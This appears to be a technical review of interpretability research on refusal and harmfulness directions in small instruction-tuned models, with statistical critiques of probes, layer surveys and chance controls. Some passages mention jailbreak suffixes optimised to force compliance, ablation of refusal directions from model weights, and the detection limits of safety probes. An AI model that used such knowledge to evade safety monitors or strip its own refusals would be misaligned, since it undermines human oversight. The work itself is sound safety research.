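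A held-out gain still does not prove that there are several directions, because a linear classifier on k coordinates computes a weighted sum of them, which is a projection onto one direction. In the example where all five axes help, that direction is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5, and the difference in means would have found it. More generally, if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best possible classifier always uses a single direction, Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀). Llorente-Saguer gives this formula in an appendix on why fitted directions are not unique. When a linear subspace probe beats the difference in means, the most likely explanation is that the difference in means was a poor choice of single direction.

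A classifier can need more than one direction only if its rule doesn't reduce to a weighted sum. Shah and colleagues use such a rule to combine their 55 probes. They take the highest output, so a prompt counts as harmful if any one probe fires. If prompts about weapons and scams shift activations in unrelated ways, this rule can detect both, whereas a single direction would be a compromise between them.

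Some studies have directly compared one direction with a full probe, though the closest ones do not concern refusal. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B on 400 prompts, half of them reasoning problems and half factual questions. On held-out prompts, the difference in means at layer 18 reached an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75 per cent. A logistic probe using all 1,024 dimensions at layer 12 got the same scores. But the full probe could not have improved on a perfect AUROC, and a classifier that saw only the prompts' words already reached 0.991. The experiment shows that one direction can handle an easy distinction, but it gives little evidence of how many directions a harder one would need.

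Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, chose a distinction with more room for improvement. They compared answerable maths and coding questions with closely matched ones that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. Across 11 instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single mean-difference direction had an average AUROC of 0.907 in the full activation space. The average fell to 0.890 when they kept only the 100 leading principal axes of the answerable prompts, and rose to 0.939 when they removed those axes instead. Removing them beat the full space in 19 of 22 combinations of model and dataset.

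The leading axes capture what the questions share, such as topic and format, so the problem of unequal variances arises here too. A linear support vector machine, which can learn to discount such axes, did about as well in the full space in three of the four cases where Du and Hu tried it. A subspace built from the axes of greatest variance may also be the wrong place to look for refusal, and a low score there wouldn't mean the model lacks the information.

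### Removing one direction and fitting another

A more demanding test removes the fitted direction from every activation and trains a new probe on what is left. If the new probe works, this is taken as evidence that more than one direction carries the concept. Llorente-Saguer ran this project-out-and-refit test on the four small instruction-tuned models mentioned earlier, once with the maximum over the tokens of the raw prompt and once with the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. Before the removal, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every case. The study reports the last-token result twice, in two experiments that appear to be the same test.

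| Model | AUROC after removal, maximum over tokens | AUROC after removal, last token | Last token, second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.516 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.540 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.657 | 0.813 | 0.601 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.680 | 0.788 | 0.729 |
| Mean | 0.598 | 0.780 | 0.713 |

Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction in each extraction, though less completely at the last token. The two reports differ for Llama and Gemma, so the exact size of the last-token drop is uncertain. A larger problem is that the test itself produces much of the drop.

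Two classes have only one mean difference, however many axes contribute to it. Once we remove it, the means of the fitting prompts coincide along every remaining direction. The study reports that a difference in means can't then be refitted, and instead uses an optimiser that adjusts the direction to raise a smoothed version of the AUROC. A logistic probe would learn nothing either, because with equal numbers of prompts per class and identical means, its training loss is lowest when all its weights are zero.

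In the toy data, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves only the coordinate along (0.8, −0.6). The four harmless prompts and the four harmful ones have the same values on it, −4.8, −1.6, 1.6 and 4.8, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same would happen with the five axes that each had a d-prime of 1, even though all five were informative. The AUROC falls towards chance whenever the procedure estimates the mean difference well, so the fall does not show how many directions make up that difference.

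Anything the optimiser still finds after the removal must come from something other than the removed mean difference. The classes may differ in the shape of their distributions. The evaluation prompts also include three datasets that were not used in the fitting, and their mean difference may not match the one removed.

Shah and colleagues ran a similar test and got the opposite result. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, both well above the small range, they removed each of the 55 probes' directions and trained new probes, which were again highly accurate. But they removed the weight vector of a trained probe, which generally differs from the mean difference. In the toy data, the trained direction is (0, 1), and removing it leaves the first coordinate, where the class means are still 3 apart and the AUROC is 0.63. At least part of the disagreement comes from the two studies removing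 different directions. Their data also differ. Shah and colleagues had only 10 harmful prompts per category, and with so few prompts in thousands of dimensions, many different directions separate the classes.

Llorente-Saguer's most informative variant removes the direction found with one extraction from the activations of another. Removing the last-token direction from the maximum-over-tokens activations changed the refitted AUROC by at most 0.02 in any of the four models, so the harm signal in those activations doesn't depend on the last-token direction. But the maximum over tokens includes information from other positions that is missing from the last token's activation, so this result doesn't show that a single activation contains two harm directions.

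### Counting directions by rank

Other studies count directions with the singular value decomposition. It finds the axis that accounts for the most of a set of vectors' total squared length, then the next such axis at right angles, and so on. Shah and colleagues applied it to their 55 probe directions. In every layer of the Llama model except the second-to-last, one axis accounted for at least 95 per cent of the total squared length. For vectors of equal length, this requires a typical cosine of about 0.95 between pairs, so a probe for weapons and a probe for scams pointed almost the same way.

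The agreement is strong, but it isn't necessarily about harm. The harmful questions all came from one dataset, and the probes seem to have shared a single set of 10 harmless prompts. Sharing the harmless set alone would give mean-difference directions a cosine of about 0.5 even if the activations were pure noise. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 also shared nine of the ten words that triggered them most, including "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield", which have no obvious connection to harm.

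The best evidence on rank in a small model comes from Labunets's study of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct. Labunets subtracted the average benign activation from the activation for each of 60 harmful prompts, then computed the stable rank of the resulting matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. The stable rank would be 1 if every row pointed the same way. It was about 1 to 3 across seven sets of prompts, at both layer 7 and layer 15.

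A stable rank this low is compatible with variation in many directions, because Labunets computes it without subtracting the average row, which is the mean difference. If the squared length of the mean difference equals the total variance among harmful prompts, and that variance is spread evenly over 500 axes, the stable rank is about 2. The low stable rank therefore shows that the shared shift is large relative to the variation between prompts, although one high-variance axis unrelated to refusal would also lower it.

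Labunets's more original finding is that the shared shift comes from how refusals begin. Safety training often teaches a model to start its refusals with the same few words. For each training example, the error signal at the last layer contains a term for the desired first token. If every refusal opens with "I", that term is the same for every example, and training pushes all the activations in a common direction. Labunets shows mathematically that the stable rank of the training targets is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common opening token, so it is 1 when all refusals open with the same token and 8 when eight opening tokens are equally common.

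To test the idea, Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions and fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse them, using between 1 and 16 different openings. The questions stayed the same, and training stopped once a copy refused at least 60 per cent of them. Copies trained on more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, mostly in the middle and late layers, and their refusals depended less on any single direction. Another experiment, without fine-tuning, showed the same trend, but it varied the openings by selecting different prompts, so the subject matter may have changed too. The fine-tuning result avoids this problem, though it comes from one model and an artificial task. It suggests that the dimension of refusal depends partly on how developers phrase the refusals in the training data.

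Several other published counts measure something different from the number of refusal directions:

- *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts the principal axes needed to cover 80 per cent of the variance among refused prompts. Wrongly refused harmless prompts needed substantially more than harmful ones. They may simply cover a wider range of subjects.
- *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) applies principal component analysis to seven refusal vectors, one for each type or combination of input, such as text with images. The first axis explains about 80 per cent of the variance, but it mainly separates long vectors from short ones.
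- *Refusal Steering* (2025) plots the coordinates of one steering vector in an 80-billion-parameter model. Their sizes decline gradually, and the study concludes that many dimensions carry refusal. But a single vector is one direction however many non-zero coordinates it has, and rotating the space would give the same vector just one.

### One direction per contrast, and cones of directions

The view that refusal has a single direction comes from Arditi and colleagues. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) both supports and challenges this view. It sorts prompts by whether they are harmful and by whether the model refuses them. The usual contrast is between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. For this contrast, directions from random samples of only 32 prompts per class had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full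 data. But the direction from contrasting refused and answered *harmless* prompts had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual one.

The cosine of 0.96 between samples shows that the estimate is precise, but not that refusal has a single direction, because any mean difference settles on one vector as the sample grows, whether one axis or fifty contribute to it. The low cosine between contrasts matters more for interpreting a probe. Both contrasts compare refused prompts with answered ones, so both should have found the same direction if a single one represented refusal as such. Harmful content must therefore account for much of the usual direction's orientation.

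Du and Hu found a similar split. The cosine between their direction for unanswerable questions and the safety-refusal direction averaged 0.240 in the full space and 0.087 after they removed the leading axes of the answerable prompts. The removed axes accounted for about four fifths of the full-space value. Shared topic and format can therefore make two directions look more alike than the distinctions they represent are.

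Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, make the strongest claim for several directions. They search for directions by their effect on the model's responses instead of averaging activations, and they report cones of directions that influence refusal. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basis directions, with no negative weights. With two basis directions it is a wedge, and every direction inside the wedge affects refusal. They also argue that two directions at right angles needn't be independent, because changing an activation along one can alter what later layers compute from the other. They therefore define independence by the effects of interventions rather than by angles.

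A model can have both cones of refusal directions and a single effective direction. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction was enough to change refusal, but this does not rule out that others would be too. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports comparable redundancy in the weights of four models, including one with 8 billion parameters. Two methods for selecting the most relevant 1 per cent of neurons agreed on only 3 to 6 per cent of their combined selections, yet either selection was enough to make a model refuse. A margin correlation would show none of this, because directions with the same effect on behaviour may differ widely in how well they separate prompts.

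Small models also differ from one another. *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct* uses a method that had found a single dominant direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat. It finds strong directions at individual layers of the Llama model, but removing any one of them only weakened refusal. Its author attributes this to a low-rank subspace, but the directions came from different layers, and a model could re-encode refusal from layer to layer without having several refusal directions at any one layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a readable direction for whether its answers were correct, in addition to refusal, whereas the results for Qwen3-1.7B suggested that only refusal could be recovered from the activations. The study recommends testing at least two architectures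 with different post-training before making general claims about small models.

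## Layer surveys of small instruction-tuned models

Layer surveys of small models disagree on where separation is greatest, and the four described here measured different things. Most of the curves in Llorente-Saguer's survey are high and nearly flat. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the curve for refusals in one model rises to the last layer. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, found a peak in the middle. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, looked for the layer that best separates safe from unsafe text.

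| Study | Small models | Classes | Activation | Split | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B | Harmful and harmless requests | Maximum over tokens, or last token | 100 per class to fit, 50 per class to choose the layer, 670 harmful and 750 harmless to test | AUROC, true-positive rate |
| Ermellino and colleagues | TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B | Safe and unsafe text, one domain at a time | One vector per prompt | 250 per class to fit, 50 per class to choose the layer, the rest to test | AUROC, then F1 |
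| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B | Refusals and wrong answers to factual questions | Last prompt token | Five-fold cross-validation | Accuracy |
| Xu | Llama-3.2-1B | Refused and answered harmful requests | Mean of the first eight response tokens | 70% to fit, 30% to test | Signal-to-noise ratio, then AUROC |

### Harmful against harmless requests

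Llorente-Saguer's four instruction-tuned models have 16 to 26 layers and 896 to 2,048 dimensions. The fitting prompts come from AdvBench, a benchmark of direct harmful instructions, and from Alpaca. The test set adds prompts from two other harm benchmarks and from the safe half of XSTest, which consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

The main measurement uses the maximum over the tokens of the plain prompt, because the survey also covers base models. On this measurement, the Qwen3.5, Llama and Gemma models exceed an AUROC of 0.92 from the early layers onwards and stay close to 1. The layers selected using the validation prompts were 22 of 24 for Qwen3.5, 5 of 16 for Llama and 19 of 26 for Gemma, but neighbouring layers would have done about as well because the curves are so flat.

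Qwen2.5 is the exception, with the dip between layers 2 and 20 described earlier. When Llorente-Saguer used the last token of the chat-formatted prompt instead and chose the layer using validation prompts, the chosen layer was 12, in the middle of the dip, and the test AUROC there was 0.991. Taking the maximum over tokens may cause the dip. If a single token has an extreme value in some coordinate, the maximum keeps that value and discards the other tokens' values there, and variation in the extreme value between prompts could then dominate the projection. This explanation is a guess, and the size of the dip is also uncertain, because a separate experiment in the same study gives an AUROC of 0.968 for maximum-over-tokens activations at layer 12, where the layer curve is supposed to be below 0.80.

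These results are better than one might expect from *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025), which argues that models need a large activation space to represent abstract concepts linearly. The paper compared prompts expressing positive and negative emotions. The two sets did not separate at layer 3 in any model, and at the final layer they formed distinct clusters only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions. Llorente-Saguer's models all have fewer. Harmful benchmark prompts may be easier to tell from everyday instructions than positive emotions are from negative ones.

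Ermellino and colleagues give a better idea of how much the data matter. At each layer they fit a linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), and choose the layer with the highest AUROC on the validation prompts. (With 500 fitting prompts and 2,048 dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so the direction also depends on how the software handles this.) They then train an ordinary linear classifier on the chosen layer. TinyLlama is the only one of their four small text-generating models listed as a chat model. Even at the chosen layer, its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was lower for harder distinctions. It was 0.98 for finance and for law, 0.86 for prompt injection, 0.75 to 0.79 for social media and 0.74 for implicit hate speech.

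The study starts from the hypothesis that one layer encodes the safe–unsafe distinction best, but its test of the selection method only requires the chosen layer's AUROC to be within 0.015 of the best layer's. The chosen layer always met this criterion. With 50 validation prompts per class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.95 is about 0.02, so the method could not reliably rank layers within that margin.

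### From AUROC to a working threshold

The next table gives Llorente-Saguer's test results for three ways of extracting the activation. Each cell shows the AUROC, the true-positive rate at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and the chosen layer. An optimiser finds the directions, starting from the difference in means.

| Model | Maximum over tokens, plain prompt | Last token, plain prompt | Last token, chat format |
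|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.988, 0.834 (22) | 0.977, 0.755 (14) | 0.991, 0.896 (12) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.979, 0.794 (22) | 0.958, 0.557 (16) | 0.988, 0.858 (18) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.988, 0.857 (5) | 0.979, 0.745 (6) | 0.999, 0.960 (11) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.981, 0.766 (19) | 0.974, 0.717 (16) | 0.994, 0.919 (15) |

The AUROCs range from 0.958 to 0.999, while the true-positive rates range from 0.557 to 0.960. For Qwen3.5, adding the chat template raises the AUROC by only 0.03 but cuts the share of harmful prompts the probe misses from 44 to 14 per cent.

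The equal-variance formulas given earlier predict true-positive rates close to the measured ones. They give 55 per cent for an AUROC of 0.958 and 81 per cent for 0.988, compared with measured rates of 56 and 86 per cent.

The true-positive rates are also much less certain than the AUROCs, because the threshold depends on only seven or eight prompts, one per cent of the 750 harmless test prompts. For Qwen2.5 with the maximum over tokens, the 95 per cent interval is 0.983 to 0.992 for AUROC and 0.71 to 0.89 for the true-positive rate.

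The detection rate also depends on which harmless prompts set the threshold. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, the 9-billion-parameter classifier, against each harmless set separately. It caught 80 to 95 per cent of harmful prompts when the harmless ones came from Alpaca, but only 15 to 31 per cent when they came from XSTest. A probe that raises false alarms on 1 per cent of everyday requests may raise them far more often for a user who asks about medicines or crime novels.

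Even if the false-positive rate really is 1 per cent, it can be too high when harmful requests are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a probe with Qwen2.5's detection rate of 0.834 would catch about 8 of them and flag about 100 harmless requests. Two larger classifiers in the comparison did better than the plain-prompt probes. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, caught 93 per cent of harmful requests at the same false-positive rate, and WildGuard, with 7 billion, caught 99.6 per cent. The last-token probes on chat-formatted prompts averaged 91 per cent, close to Llama Guard, and need only a small fraction of the computation when the model is already processing the prompt.

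### How the choice of tokens changes the result

On plain prompts, probing the last token worked less well than taking the maximum over tokens in all four models. With a chat template, the last token did better than either plain-prompt method in every model, but the maximum over tokens did almost as well with the same template (average AUROC 0.990, against 0.993 for the last token). The last token probably improved because the template ends every prompt with the same token. A plain prompt can end in any word, and the activation there partly reflects that word, which adds variation unrelated to harm.

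The choice of tokens has an even larger effect on the direction. Llorente-Saguer's maximum-over-tokens and last-token directions were about 73 degrees apart on average across the four models, with 63 degrees in Gemma and 72 to 78 degrees in the other three. The fitting method can explain little of this angle, even though one direction was optimised and the other was a plain difference in means. When applied to the same activations, the two methods gave directions only 9 degrees apart on average across the survey.

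The maximum-over-tokens direction transferred better, with an average AUROC of 0.983 on last-token activations, while the last-token direction averaged 0.940 on maximum-over-tokens activations. Two surveys could therefore report nearly perpendicular "refusal directions" for the same layer of the same model, even though both directions classify almost every prompt the same way.

The choice of tokens may also explain a disagreement about safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) computes directions at the final token from matched pairs, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and the same question about a birdhouse, and claims that removing a model's safety training collapses the separation. Llorente-Saguer found almost no change in AUROC, at most 0.003 according to the study's summary, in models whose weights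 other developers had edited to remove a refusal direction. But that comparison used the maximum over the tokens of plain prompts. Given the split that Zhao and colleagues found between the end of the request and the end of the template, a probe on the request could still work after a change that makes a probe on the final token fail. The two studies also used different prompts and modified models, so resolving the disagreement would require testing both kinds of probe on the same models.

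### Refusals against wrong answers

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* labels prompts by what the model did, which measures refusal more directly than a benchmark's harm labels do. The prompts are 784 factual questions, and a refusal means that the model declined to answer because it lacked the knowledge, not for safety reasons. The study does not establish whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction.

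Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of the questions correctly, refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. The study takes the activation at the last prompt token, reduces it to 16 principal components and trains a logistic probe to tell refusals from wrong answers. The probe's accuracy rises steadily with depth and is highest at layer 28, the last layer, where the AUROC is 0.944. A plot of the activations on their two main axes, made without using the labels, shows the same trend. The classes mix at layer 14, and the refusals form their own cluster by layer 28.

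Nearly all the model's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When the study passed the probe's direction through the model's output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The model predicts the next token directly from the last layer's activation, so a probe there should be able to detect any behaviour with a fixed opening. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers to avoid such directions. The rise therefore shows that the first word of a refusal becomes easier to predict in later layers. It doesn't establish that a decision to refuse forms gradually over the 28 layers.

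Probes trained on the same activations to predict other labels show different patterns across layers. From the early layers on, probes can detect whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends, which makes sense because nearly all such questions mention a year. Probes on the middle layers best predict whether the answer will be correct. The best layer for predicting refusals also differs between models. It is again the last layer in Llama 3.2 3B, where the probe hardly beat a classifier given only the question, and layer 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

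### Refusing against complying once the response has begun

Xu compared refusing with complying on harmful requests only, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting a harmful subject. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct received 800 harmful prompts, each with an added suffix optimised to make it comply. It refused 752 and complied with 47. Xu averaged the activations over the first eight tokens of each response and computed a signal-to-noise ratio at every layer:

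SNR = |μ₁ − μ₀|² / (s₁ + s₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means, and s₁ and s₀ measure the spread of each class around its mean. The ratio peaked at 0.275, at layer 9 of 16. On held-out responses, a detector at that layer had an AUROC of 0.960 and an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.587. The separation seems weak by the ratio, excellent by AUROC and mediocre by AUPRC.

Like the whole-vector Fisher ratio described earlier, this ratio is low because it includes scatter in all 2,048 dimensions. Suppose each class varied along only 11 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each. The total scatter would be 22, so a ratio of 0.275 would mean a squared distance of about 6 between the means. This would give a d-prime of 2.5 along the line joining them and an AUROC of 0.96. With the same ratio and scatter over more dimensions, the classes would be even easier to separate. The ratio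 of 0.275 is also unlikely to be noise. If s₁ and s₀ are average squared distances, chance differences between the means of 33 complying and 526 refusing training responses would give a ratio of at most about 0.03.

The AUPRC is lower than the AUROC because complying responses were rare. The test set had 14 of them and 226 refusals, so random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.06. Xu's accuracy of 0.883 and F1 of 0.481 imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 and raised 27 false alarms. The false alarms lower the AUROC only slightly because they are just 12 per cent of the refusals, but they lower the AUPRC much more because they outnumber the correct detections by about two to one.

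Xu's detector uses a nearest-neighbour method rather than a linear probe. Its score is a response's average distance to the five nearest refusals in the training set minus its average distance to the five nearest complying responses. Refusals lay close together, at an average distance of 1.3 from their nearest training refusals. Complying responses were scattered, about 2.9 from the refusals and 3.0 from their own class. So the detector seems to work mainly by recognising refusals, and it classifies whatever is far from them as compliance.

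It also uses words that the model has already written. The suffixes were meant to produce openings like "Sure", and refusals open differently, so an average over eight response tokens already reflects whether the model refused. Xu says that predicting the outcome from the prompt remains difficult. The peak at layer 9 also isn't specific to refusing, because other pairs of response classes differ most at that layer too. The peak was 0.568 when comparing refusals with responses to harmless prompts, and 0.253 when comparing complying responses with responses to harmless prompts.

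### Comparing the depth profiles

Two of these surveys include Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so their results can be compared on the same model. Llorente-Saguer finds that the best layer is 5 when using the maximum over the tokens of a plain prompt, 6 when using the last token of a plain prompt, and 11 when using the last token of a chat-formatted prompt. All three results use the same prompts and score, so the difference between layers 5 and 11 is due to the choice of tokens and the template, apart from sampling error. Xu finds that layer 9 is best when using the first eight response tokens, but also uses different labels and a different score, so the effect of each change can't be separated.

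Most of the difference between flat and rising curves comes from whether the labels mark harmfulness or refusal. Harmfulness can become readable as soon as the model has combined a few words of the request, while refusal can keep getting clearer up to the output. A rising curve is still weak evidence of refusal. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) found that texts on six scientific topics, such as physics and computer science, also became easier to separate towards the deeper layers in 11 language models.

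The shape of a layer curve also depends on the score used. Unlike AUROC, a signal-to-noise ratio has no upper limit, so Llorente-Saguer's flat Llama curve and Xu's peaked one might look much more alike on a common scale. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that two scores gave conflicting results in a Gemma model. A probe using every dimension separated self-harm content well, but the class means were close together relative to the spread along the difference-in-means direction. The study concludes that the signal is spread across many dimensions, though a poorly chosen single direction would produce the same result, as with the margin correlations. It also found that the direction turned substantially between the early and late layers, which a curve of scores cannot show because each layer is fitted separately.

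None of these curves can locate the layer that determines whether a model refuses, because a probe can still read a label many layers after the one that produced it, whether or not anything later depends on it. Ermellino and colleagues attempt what they call a causal validation. They subtract a multiple α of the probe's own direction from the activations of unsafe prompts and run the same probe on the result. Nearly all of the prompts change to "safe", while random directions have little effect. But subtracting α along the probe's direction lowers every margin by exactly α, so every prompt must flip once α exceeds its margin. A random direction is nearly at right angles to the probe's and barely changes the margin. The language model never processes the altered activations, so the outcome would be the same if it did not use the direction at all.

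## Chance controls: shuffled labels, random directions and the search over layers

The noise formulas given earlier apply to one direction at one layer, with independent prompts and roughly normal activations. A real pipeline also chooses a layer, and sometimes a token position and the direction's sign. Researchers can measure the chance floor of such a pipeline by breaking the link between the direction and the concept, running the same procedure again and recording the score. A few hundred repetitions give the null distribution, the range of scores the procedure produces when the direction carries no information about the concept.

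There are several ways to break that link, and each tests a different null hypothesis. A probe can pass one control and fail another.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffled-label controls go back to the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang (2019). A flexible probe can learn almost any labelling of its training data, so its accuracy may reflect the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang therefore give the data random labels, train the same kind of probe on them, and report how much better the probe does on the real labels, a difference they call selectivity.

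The control has to change for a difference-in-means direction built from one set of prompts and scored on another, as Noël (2026) explains in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Such a direction never meets the scored labels, so it cannot memorise them. The risk is that almost any direction built in the same way would also separate the test prompts. To measure this, the researcher reruns the whole pipeline:

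1. Shuffle the labels among the fitting prompts, keeping the class sizes.
2. Recompute the direction at every layer, using the same shuffle throughout.
3. Choose the layer and the sign by the same rule as before.
4. Score the result on the test prompts.

If b of N shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1). The lowest possible p-value with 20 shuffles is 1/21, or about 0.05, so a few hundred shuffles are better.

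The null hypothesis depends on which labels the researcher shuffles. If the labels are shuffled on both the fitting prompts and the test prompts, the null hypothesis is that the activations have no relation to the labels. Any difference between the two sets of prompts, even in length, makes this false. If the test prompts keep their true labels, as in Noël's version, the null hypothesis is that the labels on the fitting prompts contribute nothing to the separation. This is harder to reject, because a direction built from shuffled labels can still separate two sets of test prompts that differ in many ways.

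In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, and trained probes to predict which one the model would follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, which fell to between 0.494 and 0.498 with shuffled labels. But a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions, and which instruction came from the system prompt and which from the user reached 0.80. The shuffled-label control therefore rules out overfitting as an explanation, but leaves open how much of the probe's 0.47 margin over chance comes from simple features of the prompt.

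Shuffling must also match how the direction was computed. One set of prompts in Noël's reanalysis has 204 questions, each in two versions that differ only in the answer letter, and the direction is the average difference within pairs. To shuffle the labels, Noël flips the sign of each pair's difference at random. Shuffling labels freely across all 408 prompts would bring back the variation between questions that pairing removes, so the resulting chance floor would be for a different method.

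Shuffled labels can score higher than the true ones when scores are computed on the fitting prompts. In the toy data from the first section, the true labels gave an AUROC of 0.94 and a d-prime of 1.6. Suppose we instead label the four points furthest to the right "harmful", namely (2, 0), (6, 0), (5, 4) and (9, 4). The difference in means now points along (1, 0), the irrelevant coordinate, and on the same eight points the AUROC is 1.0 and d-prime is 2.8. These scores are higher because the meaningless labelling happens to line up with the axis of greatest variance.

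### Isotropic random directions

Drawing random directions is quicker than shuffling labels. To draw an isotropic direction, the researcher samples each coordinate independently from a standard normal distribution and scales the vector to length one, which makes all orientations equally likely. The null hypothesis is that the probe's direction separates the classes no better than a random one.

It is tempting to assume that a blind choice has an AUROC of 0.5. Noël derives what it has instead. Let δ be the difference between the class means and tr(Σ) the sum of the within-class variances over all D coordinates. On average, a random direction catches 1/D of the squared gap and 1/D of the total variance. The D cancels, leaving

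d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

which is twice the whole-vector Fisher ratio described earlier. If the classes differ by two standard deviations along one of 2,048 equally variable axes, this gives a d-prime of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.51, so a random direction is nearly useless. Real activations are less tidy. On Noël's evaluation prompts, the ratio was 100 to 1,000 times larger than 1/D, the formula predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and the measured average was 0.599.

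The same formula applies to Xu's result for Llama-3.2-1B. A signal-to-noise ratio of 0.275 at layer 9 implies that a typical random direction has a d-prime of about 0.74, or an AUROC of 0.70 once we choose the better sign. Xu's detector reached 0.960, which is much better than a random direction, but the fair baseline is 0.70 rather than 0.5.

### Covariance-matched random directions

A difference in means tends to lean towards the high-variance axes, a tendency that isotropic random directions lack. To include it in the control, the researcher estimates the covariance matrix Σ̂ of the activations and draws vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ̂. The null hypothesis is then that the probe's direction has the score or angle expected of a vector drawn this way.

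These draws closely approximate shuffled labels at a single layer. When we shuffle the labels and subtract one class mean from the other, the resulting vector's covariance is proportional to that of the activations. The two controls should therefore agree if they use the same prompts and the sample is large enough for the class means to be roughly normal.

The choice of null can change whether the cosine between two directions counts as significant. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared directions in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 dimensions, and found that 5 per cent of covariance-matched draws had an absolute cosine above 0.070. For isotropic draws, the corresponding threshold is about 0.03. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore be significant against the isotropic null but not against the covariance-matched one.

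Reblitz-Richardson also applied the matched control to a refusal direction in GPT-OSS-20B that seemed to respond to the model's reasoning. Changing the reasoning text before the answer moved the activation towards "comply" along this direction in all eight cases measured after the answer began. But about one in five of the 500 covariance-matched random directions showed a shift at least as large. The text had changed the activation in many directions at once, and Reblitz-Richardson does not count the movement as evidence about refusal.

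The matched null can fail when one coordinate dominates Σ̂, because nearly all the random draws then point along that coordinate and resemble one another. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a companion paper on methods, reports that a single coordinate holds 59 per cent of the activation variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.4 per cent for the largest coordinate in OLMo-3. The 95th percentile of the cosine between two random draws was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, so two real directions could be very similar and still not exceed that threshold.

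With a separation score, the same outlier instead makes all the random directions score about as well as the outlier coordinate alone. If that coordinate has nothing to do with harm, the floor is near 0.5 and almost any real direction exceeds it. The remedy in both cases is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the directions and the null. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. In OLMo-3, which had no such outlier, the conclusions were the same with and without the division, so the step probably does not create results by itself.

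### Few effective dimensions at the end of the prompt

In these controls, the participation ratio (PR) determines how similar two unrelated directions will look. Two independent covariance-matched draws typically have an absolute cosine of about 1/√PR, which is 0.02 for a PR of 2,000 and 0.32 for a PR of 10.

Reblitz-Richardson measured the ratio at the template token just before the reply, where researchers usually look for refusal, and at the last token of the text itself. Each model was tested on 240 texts, except GPT-OSS-20B, which was tested on 128. All four models are larger than those in the small range.

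| Model | Template token before the reply | Last content token |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | not reported |

Reblitz-Richardson usually quotes the GPT-OSS figure after per-coordinate standardisation, which is 12.8. Reblitz-Richardson permuted each coordinate's values independently across the texts, which keeps every variance but destroys the correlations. The real ratios were only 4 to 8 per cent of the permuted ones, so the low ratios do not come from a few high-variance coordinates or from the limited sample. One likely reason for them is that all the prompts share the same template ending.

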